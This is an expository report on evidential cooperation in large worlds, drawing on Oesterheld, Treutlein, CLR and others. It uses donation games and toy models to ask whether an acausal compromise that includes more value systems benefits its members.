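# Is a wider compromise always better? The costs of including many value systems in an acausal deal

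## How agents who never interact could reach a compromise

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents can benefit each other even if they are too far apart in the universe ever to affect one another. On this view, an agent who decides to help goals other than her own has reason to think that agents elsewhere who reason as she does have decided the same, and that some of them are helping hers. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, first discussed the idea at length, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The literature is small, and part of it comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that does not currently treat ECL as a priority, according to its *Overview*.

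Anyone who accepts ECL has to decide whose goals to help. Agents who rank outcomes by the same set of goals share a value system, and a large universe may contain a vast number of value systems. Helping as many as possible seems generous, and perhaps prudent, since the agents who hold a neglected value system may be the ones who could have helped one's own. Whether a wider compromise is better for its participants depends on how agents could compromise without contact.

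### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Replying C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while replying D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own money. The players also learn from the letter that all twenty think in similar ways about odd decision problems like this one.

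If everyone replies C, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. A lone defector among nineteen cooperators does best, with $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other nineteen do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. Game theorists call D the dominant strategy and would ordinarily advise playing it, but if all twenty players follow that advice, each gets $33 less than if they had all replied C.

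To see the argument for C, suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, in identical circumstances. If they decide deterministically, they will all make the same choice as her, so she gets $38 if she chooses C and $5 if she defects. Real players are not copies, and the more their thinking differs, the less one player's choice reveals about the rest. But C can pay even if the link is imperfect. Choosing C forgoes $5 and each additional cooperator brings in $2, so on this reasoning C pays if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, which is an average increase of about 13 percentage points in each one's probability of cooperating.

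Hofstadter used the term superrationality for this reasoning, in which an agent chooses as if similar reasoners will choose alike, and so cooperates without contact. Causal decision theorists reject it because they think an agent should consider only what her action causes, and one player's posted reply doesn't affect what the other nineteen think. Evidential decision theorists think she should choose the action with the highest expected utility given that she takes it, which lets her count what her choice indicates about the others. Oesterheld finds the case against the causal theory much stronger than the case for it, but acknowledges that the profession leans towards the causal theory. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the classic test case for the two theories, and about 20% gave the evidential answer.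 Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal theory.

Even people who accept superrationality can seldom use it with those around them, because they usually know too much about how the others will behave. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learned to predict the players' replies almost perfectly, and who tells a player before she sends hers that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she loses her reason to cooperate. People on Earth can similarly use track records, reputations and a shared psychology to predict each other.

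### A universe full of similar reasoners

Many physicists think that the universe extends far beyond the observable part, perhaps without end, and several theories posit other universes. Oesterheld calls any world of this kind a "multiverse" if it is large enough to hold very many agents. We have no record of how agents have behaved in regions from which no light can reach us. If such agents exist, a person's own decision is among the few pieces of evidence she has about theirs.

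Numbers that large also make up for weak similarity. Suppose, as Oesterheld does, that 99.99% of agents have never heard of superrationality and that their choices have no connection with ours. Suppose also that the rest include only a billion agents who are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we can then expect ten million more agents to cooperate than if we don't. The many agents who do nothing in return don't change that figure.

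Oesterheld illustrates this kind of cooperation with two agents who face diminishing returns in pursuing their own values at home. One cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her value system, or help build a flourishing society of artists, scientists and explorers, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. The other agent lives far away and cares mainly about art and how interesting the world is. Her world is already full of interesting things, but the people who made it so ignored its wars, loneliness and blood sports. She could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values. Both agents do far better by their own values if each works on what the other cares about than if each makes the small improvements still available at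 home. Neither can observe or reward the other, so their situation resembles the donation game.

Oesterheld calculates when cooperation is worthwhile in an idealised case with *n* agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each agent can produce either *b*<sub>own</sub> units for her own value system or *b*<sub>other</sub> units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If all of them choose to help others, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one decision. Over *n* such decisions, she can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*<sub>other</sub> = *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> units. Cooperation is therefore the better policy whenever *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> exceeds *b*<sub>own</sub>, and an agent's own values get no priority. With the suffering reducer's numbers and a single beneficiary, *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> is 100 and *b*<sub>own</sub> is 1. Oesterheld grants that the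 perfect symmetry is unrealistic and offers the calculation as an illustration.

The agent who receives help need not be the one who repays it. If the first of three agents can help only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the first, all three still gain when each of them helps. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* therefore advises an agent to follow her comparative advantage by helping the value system that she can help while giving up less than other agents would. The same text distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which two parties, probably very advanced machines, would simulate one another's reasoning to verify that each will keep its side of a bargain. In ECL, an agent treats her own decision as evidence of how similar minds decide, without simulating them.

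ECL depends on several assumptions. The universe must contain many agents who reason about such problems the way we do. Some of them must have different goals from ours, since we have nothing to exchange with agents who already share our goals. They must also care about what happens in places they will never see, and be able to help one another without giving up much. Not every value system will meet these conditions. Philosophers dispute the decision theory behind ECL, and even in an introduction meant to be sympathetic, CLR concedes that it is far from clear whether ECL has any bearing on how people should act. The question of how wide a compromise should be arises only if ECL works, so the rest of this report assumes that it does.

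### What the agents would maximize

In the donation game everyone has the same two options, so there is no doubt about what cooperating means. Distant civilisations would differ in their resources, their knowledge and the opportunities open to them. They need a common standard that tells each of them what to do in her own circumstances. Oesterheld proposes a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions that every one of them is supposed to maximize:

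u*(a) = λ₁u₁(a) + λ₂u₂(a) + … + λₙuₙ(a)

Here *a* is the list of all the agents' actions, uᵢ measures how good the result is according to value system *i*, and λᵢ is the weight of that value system.

A version of John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a result from welfare economics, supports using a sum. Suppose the compromise must respect unanimity, meaning that it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator likes it at least as much. The theorem then implies that the compromise is a weighted sum with no negative weights. The theorem does not fix the weights, so it even permits a compromise in which an agent gives all the weight to herself.

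A simple case from Oesterheld, with numbers added here for illustration, shows why an agent should not favour herself. Two agents in symmetrical positions can each either take 100 units for themselves or give 105 to the other. If both count their own values 10% more heavily, each treats her own 100 units as worth 110, so both keep them and end up with 100. With equal weights, both would have given and ended up with 105. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something in this way, and he had no proof. Treutlein (2023) proved it for a class of cases in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In his model, if the agents maximize sums with different weights and the range of results open to each agent has a smooth boundary, some other combination of actions would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

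The proof assumes additive separability, meaning that an agent's total utility is the sum of separate contributions from each agent's actions, including her own. In symbols, uᵢ(a) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ), where uᵢⱼ is what agent *j*'s action contributes to the goals of agent *i*. The assumption is more plausible for ECL than for ordinary life, where people's actions interfere with each other. It holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, since a happy life in one region adds the same amount whatever happens in the others. It fails for someone who cares about average happiness across the universe. It also fails for someone who wants the Riemann hypothesis settled at least once, because the value of a proof here depends on whether another civilisation has found one. Oesterheld proves that where the assumption holds, the compromise utility function is also a sum of separate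 contributions from each agent's actions, so each agent can maximize her part without guessing what the others are doing.

Treutlein's model also simplifies by assuming a finite number of agents who maximize expected utility, finite amounts at stake, and a single decision that everyone sticks to. Assuming a finite number of agents fits ECL poorly, since the universes large enough to make ECL interesting may well be infinite.

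### Measuring the gains

Bargaining theorists call the outcome assumed to follow if there is no compromise the disagreement point. A value system's gains from trade are what it receives under the compromise beyond what it would receive at the disagreement point. For ECL, the obvious candidate for this point is the outcome in which every agent pursues her own values in her own region, though Treutlein regards the choice as an open problem.

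In Treutlein's two-party example, Alice controls 10 units of a resource in one place and Bob controls 5 in another. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her goals in either place. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, where *x* units spent on them yield a utility of √(2x). At the disagreement point, where each spends only on their own goals, Alice has a utility of 10 and Bob has √10, or about 3.16.

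Many different compromises would leave both better off. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In this case, Alice spends about 8.15 units on her own goals and 1.85 on Bob's, while Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice's goals and 1.85 on his own. Alice's utility rises to about 11.31 and Bob's to about 3.84. Their gains of 1.31 and 0.68 multiply to 0.89. If each spent 2 units on Bob's goals instead, the gains would be 1 and 0.84, with a smaller product of 0.84.

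The extra value comes from pursuing Bob's goals in two places. Bob's goals receive about 3.7 units in the compromise rather than 5, but they yield more than before because returns have not fallen very far in either place. The 1.3 units this frees are Alice's entire gain.

Multiplying the gains, rather than adding them, makes the choice of units irrelevant. If someone measured Bob's utility on a scale a hundred times as fine, every product would grow a hundredfold and the same outcome would still come first. Treutlein suggests that agents in many places might independently think of a rule with simple properties like this one, so each could expect similar reasoners to settle on it. The argument is informal, and the model also differs from ECL, where no bargaining takes place and nobody has a full list of the other parties. In a bargaining game, one refusal sends everyone back to the disagreement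 point, whereas superrational agents could drop one party and continue as a smaller group. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of outcomes from which no subgroup can secure more for all its members by leaving.

### Three meanings of inclusion

In writing on ECL, "including" a value system in the compromise has more than one meaning. In one sense, a value system is included if it has a positive weight λ in the compromise utility function. But weight alone doesn't guarantee much influence. Oesterheld notes that even a heavily weighted value system will hardly affect an agent's decisions if she is very unsure what its holders want.

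Including a value system in a compromise can also mean giving it attention. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* argues that people who consulted a detailed model of the compromise utility function before every decision would spend great effort on a very noisy answer. They would do better with cooperation heuristics, simple rules that approximate the function for agents with limited time and knowledge. One such rule is to benefit other cooperators' value systems considerably when this is possible at little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. For unfamiliar value systems, CLR proposes a kind of lottery in which each person studies a given value system with a probability proportional to how common it is. A rare value system then keeps its weight even though most cooperators never think about it.

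Finally, including a value system can mean requiring the compromise to leave its holders better off by their own values. Treutlein insists on this for every participant, arguing that an agent who expects to lose from a compromise will not join it.

One of Treutlein's examples shows how much the three can differ. Player 1 can carry on as usual, which lowers player 2's utility by 3 and leaves her own unchanged, or she can stop, which lowers her own utility by 1 and leaves player 2's unchanged. Player 2 can carry on as usual, which raises her own utility by 3 and doesn't affect player 1's. Her only alternative is worse for both of them. With no compromise, both carry on and both end with 0. Suppose they instead maximize the sum of their utilities with equal weights. Scaling each utility function by how much it varies across the possible outcomes gives the same weights here. The sum is highest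 when player 1 stops and player 2 carries on, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 3.

Player 1 has as much weight as player 2 in this compromise, but she is worse off than she would be without it. She also gains nothing from player 2's attention to her values, because player 2 does what she would have done anyway and could have done it without knowing anything about those values. If player 1 were in the group that must gain, there would be no deal, because no outcome in the game gives her more than 0. Treutlein devised the example as an objection to that way of setting weights; the point about attention is an inference from the same payoffs.

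Whether a wider compromise is better depends on how it affects the existing members. Suppose a group S has settled on a compromise, and let Uᵢ(S) be the utility that member *i* can expect from it. When a further value system *j* joins, in one or more of the three senses, the test is whether Uᵢ(S with *j*) is at least as high as Uᵢ(S) for every existing member *i*. Checking that each member still gains relative to the disagreement point is not enough, because she may have been gaining more in the smaller group. In Treutlein's game, if one treats a lone player as a group of one, the answer depends on which player was there first. Player 2's utility rises from 0 to 3 when player 1 joins her, but player 1's falls from 0 to −1 when player 2 joins her.

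## The case for including every cooperating value system

Treutlein's game has only two players, and player 2 can do nothing for player 1. In a large universe, another agent might be able to help player 1, and the case for including every cooperator starts from that possibility. Its premises come from Oesterheld, Treutlein and CLR, although CLR rejects the conclusion for agents with limited time to think.

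### Why all members should use the same weights

Suppose two agents each divide their efforts between value systems X and Y. The first can produce 3 more units for X by giving up 1 unit for Y. The second, in different circumstances, can produce 1 more unit for Y for each unit it gives up for X. If the first gives up 1 unit for Y and the second gives up 2 units for X, X gains 3 and loses 2, while Y gains 2 and loses 1. Both value systems end up 1 unit ahead without either agent using extra resources.

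A swap like this is possible whenever the two agents' exchange rates between X and Y differ, and Treutlein's proof that members must share one set of weights relies on this. An agent who maximizes a weighted sum keeps shifting her effort until her exchange rate matches her weights. If she counts a unit for X twice as heavily as a unit for Y, she will give up as many as 2 units for Y to get one more for X. Agents with the same weights therefore stop at the same exchange rate and have no swaps left to make, while agents with different weights stop at different rates. The proof assumes that exchange rates change gradually. Where they jump, agents with slightly different weights can make the same choices, in which case the difference does no harm.

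Treutlein takes the list of players as given, but his result also bears on who should be on it. If a group gives some value system no weight, and the holders of that value system care about nothing else, the two sides are using different weights. In the model, excluding those holders therefore misses a possible improvement. The result does not determine who would benefit, and the newcomer might receive the entire gain.

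The first bit of help to a newcomer also takes very little away from the helper's own goals. Treutlein points out that an agent who has pursued only her own goals loses nothing at the margin when she starts to help someone else, an idea the economist Robin Hanson called marginal charity. Suppose an agent can produce any amounts *x* for her own goals and *y* for another's as long as *x*² + *y*² = 1. Working only for herself, she produces 1. If she produces 0.1 for the other agent, she produces only 0.005 less for herself. If the other agent does the same for her, each ends up with 1.095. Further help takes more away from the helper's goals, and once each is giving about 0.71, a little more help takes away as much as it adds. By then each has about 1.41. In other cases the loss grows so steeply after the first bit of help that hardly any trade is worthwhile.

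In the form the proof requires, the assumption that exchange rates change gradually implies that every agent can help every value system at least a little. In a large universe, many agents will be unable to help particular value systems at all, so the case for including those value systems needs a further argument.

### What members lose by leaving someone out

People whose values a compromise ignores have no reason to take part in it. CLR describes how one might argue from this for helping as many value systems as possible, since each one helped gives more agents an incentive to join. Agents in distant regions will never observe whether others neglect their values, so their incentive depends on what they can infer. An agent with unusual values can consider which rule the other cooperators are likely to follow. If that rule leaves her out, she would give something up by cooperating and get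 nothing in return.

A variation on the donation game shows how excluding some players can hurt those who remain. Suppose cooperating sends $2 to every other player on a list of fifteen and nothing to the remaining five. Each of the five gets nothing from anyone else's cooperation, so she defects and takes her $5. Each player on the list then receives $2 from fourteen cooperators instead of nineteen, for a total of $28 instead of $38. The list doesn't save the cooperators any money, because cooperating costs the same whether it benefits fourteen people or nineteen. The case for inclusion would be weaker if cooperators had to divide a fixed amount of help among the recipients.

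Oesterheld has a different worry about exclusion. Some value systems are awkward to include because their goals are not additively separable, such as the wish to see the Riemann hypothesis settled at least once. Ignoring them would be easier, but an agent's decision to do so is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are also ignoring value systems they find inconvenient, possibly including hers. Oesterheld thinks that even looking for an exclusion rule that favours oneself is a reason to expect others to do the same. The argument is informal, and its strength depends on how broadly agents' decisions about exclusion resemble one another.

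A larger membership also offers more chances to help someone cheaply. According to *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, the value that an agent can contribute to others probably grows with the diversity of their goals. Oesterheld's puzzle about three players who own cakes shows how an extra member can create such chances:

| | Owns at the start | Preference | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
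| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | vanilla worth 2, strawberry 1 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | strawberry worth 4, vanilla 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | both worth 1 | 1 |

If only players 1 and 2 trade, player 1 can give up her strawberry cake for two vanilla cakes, which brings their utilities to 6 and 5. If player 3 joins, she can send half of her strawberry cake to player 2, who then gives away her last vanilla cake, three quarters to player 3 and one quarter to player 1. The three players' utilities are now 6.5, 6 and 1.25. Everyone is better off than before player 3 joined, including player 1, who gave player 3 nothing.

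The same cakes also allow a worse result for the first two players. Oesterheld mentions a redistribution that gives the three players 5, 4 and 2, but only to show that all of them can do better than by keeping their own cakes. Players 1 and 2 could have had 6 and 5 in the two-player trade, which Oesterheld does not consider. So adding a member can make it possible for everyone to gain, but whether the existing members do gain depends on the weights.

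### Helping agents who cannot help back

The agents a cooperator helps can differ from the agents who help her, as in the earlier case of three agents who each help the next. Oesterheld develops this idea with several variants of the donation game.

In the donation circle, six players each have a successor, and the sixth player's successor is the first. Each player chooses between giving her successor $5 (cooperating) and giving herself $2 (defecting). Each gets $5 if they all cooperate and $2 if they all defect, but no player can repay the person who benefits her. If they played many rounds and saw their predecessors' choices, they could in principle sustain cooperation by copying those choices. A single player who failed to do so would end the cooperation, and the risk of this grows with every player added.

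Superrational cooperation requires only a strong enough connection between a player's choice and her predecessor's, so it doesn't depend on the chain. A player who cooperates gives up $2 and gains $5 if her predecessor also cooperates. Cooperating therefore pays if it raises the probability that her predecessor cooperates by more than 40 percentage points. This threshold is the same however many players are in the circle.

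In the donation ladder, players stand in a line and each can benefit only the next one, so no one can repay a favour, even indirectly, however often they play. But the players do not know their positions. On a list of a hundred, a player has a 99% chance of having a predecessor. If all of them decide alike, cooperating brings her $4.95 on average, compared with $2 for defecting. Oesterheld also describes a donation tree, in which a player can either take $5 or give $2 each to at least three people further down the list. The people she helps can never repay her, but someone above her probably faces the same choice.

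Oesterheld thinks cooperation across the universe may often work this way. He imagines a man called Luca, who cares about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation cannot produce it. Luca therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could simulate. The inhabitants of those universes do care about what happens in his, and he has found ways to promote their values with very little loss to his own, but they can do nothing for him. Oesterheld argues that Luca should help them anyway, because helping them makes it more likely that other agents, including some he could never help, are promoting his values.

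The argument for helping those lower on the ladder can fail when players know their positions. The first player has no predecessor whose choice could resemble hers, so she defects. The second can work this out, which removes his own reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to each later player. Oesterheld sees two ways to prevent this. Players far down the ladder might not trace the argument back to the start, and simply note that their predecessors are in nearly the same position as they are. Or the players might be "updateless", following the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions. Humans at least don't know their positions, since we have no idea who can help us and whom they in turn depend on.

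A similar problem arises at the other end of the ladder, although Oesterheld does not discuss it. Suppose the players decide to help only those who help some other member. The last player helps nobody, so they drop her. The second-to-last player could help only her, so he can no longer help any remaining member, and they drop him too. If the players keep applying this rule, they eventually drop everyone, even though they meant to exclude only unproductive members.

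Treutlein agrees that indirect exchange allows larger gains than direct exchange. He also warns that it can include players who receive help but benefit no one, and that the other players may do better in arrangements that exclude them.

CLR argues that a more inclusive compromise is not always better, but it grants that agents with infinite computing power would gain the most from a compromise that included everyone interested in ECL. Such agents could work out exactly what the compromise utility function implies in every situation, and so would find the best way to give all participants equal gains. CLR does not prove this, and it assumes the function's weights are chosen to equalize the gains. It objects to including everyone because real agents must spend time and effort understanding each additional value system.

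### Who falls outside the compromise

"Everyone" in this argument means every cooperator who can take part. Oesterheld sets five conditions for taking part. An agent must care about regions where other cooperators might live, and the agents there must have some power to promote her values. She must care to some extent about the state of the world, not only about her own actions or state of mind. Others must be able to learn enough about her values to act on them, and the exchange must produce gains.

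Many people whose ethics are based on rules can still meet the requirement to care about the state of the world. Only 23.6% of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey described their ethics as consequentialist, which means judging actions by their results. But Oesterheld notes that people who follow moral rules often also want others to follow them. For example, distant agents can't help someone whose only concern is never to commit murder herself, but they can help her if she also wants there to be fewer murders overall.

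Oesterheld uses an invented species, the Namuhs, to show how agents can reason as we do and still be impossible to help. The Namuhs think about decision theory even more readily than humans do, but they care only about members of their own species, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do can make their world better or worse by their standards. He also imagines a civilisation that is better at mathematics than anyone else and wants interesting theorems to be discovered, but places no value on discovering one twice. Its members will probably find whatever we could have found for them.

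An exchange can also fail because the goals compete for the same resources. A queen in one universe wants as many paperclips as possible, a king in another wants as many staples as possible, and each has 100 tons of steel. Any steel that one of them uses for the other's goal is unavailable for their own, so no exchange leaves both better off. If they become more efficient as they make more of one product, splitting their production between the two is worse than each making only what they want. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources serve some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

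None of the five conditions requires an agent to be moral. Oesterheld describes a donation game among twenty sadists in which the prizes are hours of torture instead of dollars, and the reasoning in favour of cooperating is the same. He takes decision theory to be about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. An agent also doesn't need to know about the wider universe. Oesterheld imagines people in a universe with very simple laws who have no reason to suspect that others exist and cooperate superrationally only among themselves. He thinks outsiders have good reason to help them, even though these people will never think of helping anyone elsewhere.

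Oesterheld allows one further exclusion, arguing that a superrational agent can safely ignore anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally at all. If similar reasoners adopt the same rule, it will never exclude her, so she saves effort without losing any help. He considers any stricter rule risky because others might then adopt one that excludes her.

Correlation between decisions is a matter of degree, however, so this line is not sharp. For two agents who can each help the other or keep a smaller benefit, Oesterheld derives the condition for cooperating:

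*b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub> / [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]

Here P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if she does, and P(C | D) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if she defects. If the other agent is 80% likely to make the same choice as her, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so helping must produce at least five thirds of what she gives up. If the other agent is only 51% likely to make the same choice, the difference is 0.02, and helping must produce at least fifty times what she gives up.

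*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* derives the same kind of threshold by assuming that two agents' decisions are either fully linked or not linked. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the probability of a link is above one third. Because the payoffs are additively separable, this threshold doesn't depend on how likely Bob is to cooperate without a link. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the payoffs are no longer separable, and the threshold lies between one third and one half. Alice then has to estimate what an unlinked Bob would do, because the threshold depends on it.

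Both calculations concern two agents who can help each other directly. Oesterheld leaves open whether the strength of the correlation matters in the same way in circles and ladders, where each agent helps a different agent from the one who can help it. He also asks whether cooperators would split into clusters according to how strongly their decisions correlate, particularly if the correlation is strongest among agents who share a value system.

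### The values of distant AI systems

That possibility matters for AI systems elsewhere in the universe. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers whether ECL gives humans reason to care about the values of misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose values are very different from those their creators' species intended. He calls this more complicated than the reason to care about the civilisations such AIs might trade with. Oesterheld's conditions do not exclude an agent for being a machine or for having strange goals. If a distant AI cares about what happens in our region and reasons about ECL, the main doubt is whether a human's decision is evidence about what the AI will do.

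The same doubt arises between humans with different values, and *Implications of ECL* gives an argument on each side. The reasoning for ECL is nearly the same whatever one's values are. A person who cares mostly about preventing suffering and one who cares mostly about creating good lives would both be asking whether to help the other's cause, so each one's answer should be about equally good evidence of what both groups will decide. But a decision may be evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to oneself and in especially similar situations, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity.

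Finnveden is very uncertain which argument is right. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his. At 10%, it would make sense to help them when he could do more than ten times as much for their values as for his. The suffering reducer who could produce 100 units for others or 1 for herself would still cooperate, and would stop only if the figure fell below 1%.

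Finnveden's guess is about other humans. He thinks similar arguments apply to distant AIs, but considers it less likely that our choices correlate with theirs. He would also be surprised if ECL required people to give a random alien civilisation's values more than half the weight of their own. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he tentatively estimates that cooperation with evolved aliens makes such interventions 1.5 to 10 times as important. He treats cooperation with misaligned AIs as a separate question.

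Oesterheld notes that two AIs built on the same decision theory might correlate with each other more strongly than two humans do. Distant AIs could therefore be excellent partners for one another but poor ones for us. *Implications of ECL* raises the idea of building AI so that, even if it turns out misaligned, its inclinations and values would help humans cooperate with misaligned AIs elsewhere. Finnveden finds it hard to tell which such changes would do more good than harm, and he does not think the possibility makes alignment work much less valuable.

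DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, takes a more sceptical view, which applies to humans and early AIs and probably to advanced AIs too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. Oesterheld accepted that values and ways of deciding might be correlated to some extent, but thought it very unlikely that the correlation was strong enough to make superrationality much less important. If DiGiovanni is right, an agent's decisions correlate mainly with those of people who share her goals, so she has little evidence that anyone else will help her, however many value systems she includes.

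## Why more members do not by themselves mean more gain

Suppose DiGiovanni is wrong, and an agent's decisions do correlate with those of many agents who have other goals. It is then tempting to include as many value systems as possible, so as to attract more helpers. Lukas Gloor, who wrote *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* for CLR in 2018, replies that these helpers will never work for her goals alone. They will give her goals only a proportionate share of their attention and resources, and the share shrinks as the compromise takes in more value systems. Step by step, the argument runs:

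1. When a compromise includes another value system, more agents have a reason to cooperate.
2. Each cooperator divides her effort among all the value systems in the compromise, so each value system gets only a share of it.
3. The more value systems there are, the smaller the share.
4. The number of value systems in a compromise is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a larger gain from it.

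CLR says only that agents have no "overriding incentive" to include as many value systems as they can, which leaves open whether a wider compromise is better, worse or the same. In a wider compromise more agents help, but each helps less, and CLR does not calculate which effect is larger. Its one illustration is that an agent needs less time to find her comparative advantage among three value systems than among three hundred. This illustration concerns only the effort of thinking, and each value system's share would shrink even if thinking took no effort.

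### A model with equal shares

We can compare the two effects with a simple model, made up here for illustration. Suppose all value systems are equally common, and the holders of each control one unit of resources in their own region. If they spend the whole unit on their own goals, they produce 1 for those goals. Without a compromise, nobody else helps them, so their payoff is 1.

Suppose *m* value systems form a compromise. The holders of each system spend 1/*m* of their unit on each member's goals, including their own. With additive separability, a member's payoff is the sum of what the *m* regions produce for her goals.

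If returns are linear, spending *x* in a region produces *x*. Each of the *m* regions contributes 1/*m* to a member's goals, for a total of *m* × 1/*m* = 1, which is what she would have had alone. If spending *x* produces √*x*, each region contributes √(1/*m*), for a total of *m* × √(1/*m*) = √*m*. The table gives each member's payoff for these two cases and two others.

| Members (*m*) | Linear returns, *x* | Square-root returns, √*x* | Levelling returns, 2*x*/(1 + *x*) | Increasing returns, *x*² |
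|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

Each value system receives one unit of effort in total, however many members the compromise has. Alone, it gets the whole unit in one region, while in a compromise of a hundred members it gets a hundredth of a unit in each of a hundred regions. The compromise changes only the size of the portions, so it helps if small portions produce more per unit of effort than large ones. They do when returns diminish, and they produce the same when returns are linear. In both cases, adding a member never makes the others worse off in this model, as long as including it adds no overhead.

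However, the benefit of each additional member falls quickly. With square-root returns, the second member adds 0.41 to each existing member's payoff, the third adds 0.32 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Even a small effort to study the hundredth value system would cancel its contribution.

The square-root payoffs also grow without limit only because the first small amount of effort in a region is extraordinarily productive. With levelling returns, that first amount produces at most twice as much per unit of effort as a whole unit does, so the payoff stays below 2 however many members join. With three members, each already has half of the gain she could ever get.

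These results hold only if newcomers bring resources of their own. If a third value system joined two others and contributed nothing, the payoff to each of the original two would fall from 1.41 to 1.15 under square-root returns.

Treutlein also finds that the gains from compromise depend on diminishing returns. In two of his toy models, two value systems start with equal resources and adopt the Nash bargaining solution. They gain more with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns, because logarithmic returns diminish faster.

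### Where diminishing returns come from

An example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) shows why returns might diminish. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if this destroys most habitats. The two sides compete for control of the future with equal chances of winning. A side gets 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so each has an expected payoff of 50.

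Suppose they agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. The ecologists might find the result about 60% as good as complete victory. Both sides then get 60 for certain. Returns diminish because each side can secure what it cares about most first.

The two sides in Tomasik's example compete for a single future, but the example also applies to ECL if each side controls its own region. If each pursues only its own values, it gets 100 from its own region and 0 from the other. If both carry out the compromise, each side gets 60 from each region, or 120 in total.

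With increasing returns, dilution is harmful even when including others takes no extra resources, as with the queen and king who did better by each making only one product. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If she and a partner each gave half of their region to the other's goals, she would have two half-regions, each worth a quarter as much to her as a whole one. Their total value is the 0.50 in the last column of the table. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but advises caution about the possibility.

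The gain also depends on where returns diminish. The square-root payoffs assume that returns diminish separately in each region. Someone might instead want the universe to contain great music, and care less about each further piece wherever it is. The compromise still gives her goal one unit of effort in total, so spreading that unit over many regions gains her nothing. Treutlein notes that additive separability excludes such value systems, and he accepts this limitation because the assumption makes the analysis much easier.

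### Convergent priorities and comparative advantages

In the equal-share model, every region offers the same opportunities and each unit of effort serves only one value system. Neither is likely to be true of a large universe. According to CLR, the gains from ECL come from convergent priorities and comparative advantages, which the model leaves out, and not from the number of participants.

A convergent priority is a project that several value systems favour, even if none of them ranks it first. CLR's examples include reducing existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) and encouraging people to judge actions by their consequences. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* adds the project of ensuring that any superintelligent AIs can cooperate with other AIs.

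Suppose value systems A, B, C and D each have a favourite project, where a unit of effort is worth 1 to that value system and nothing to the others. A unit of effort on a shared project is worth 0.6 to all four. An agent who considers only her own effort prefers her favourite project. But if the holders of each value system put one unit into the shared project, each value system gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 instead of 1. There is no dilution, because nobody has to divide her effort among the four value systems.

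A larger group is not always better. CLR imagines A, B, C and D working on one priority while E, F, G and H work on another. Suppose both groups get 2.4 per member. If all eight switched to a single project worth 0.2 to each of them, each would get only 1.6. To do better than the two separate projects, the common one would have to be worth more than 0.3 to every member. As a group grows, the projects that all its members favour may be worth less to each of them. This is an inference from made-up numbers, but CLR does note that value systems with unusual priorities benefit less from this kind of cooperation.

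The groups can overlap. In CLR's picture, A, F and H might also share a third priority and spend part of their effort on it. An agent who concentrates on a shared priority directly helps only the value systems that favour it, but her choice is also evidence that similar reasoners in other groups are coordinating on their own shared priorities.

Comparative advantages can produce gains even when returns are linear. In the donation circle, for example, each of the six players gets $5 instead of $2 when they all help their successors. A seventh player who could help only herself would add nothing for the other six. If she could give one of them $10, including her might be well worth it. How much a new value system adds depends on what its holders can do for the others and what the others can do for it.

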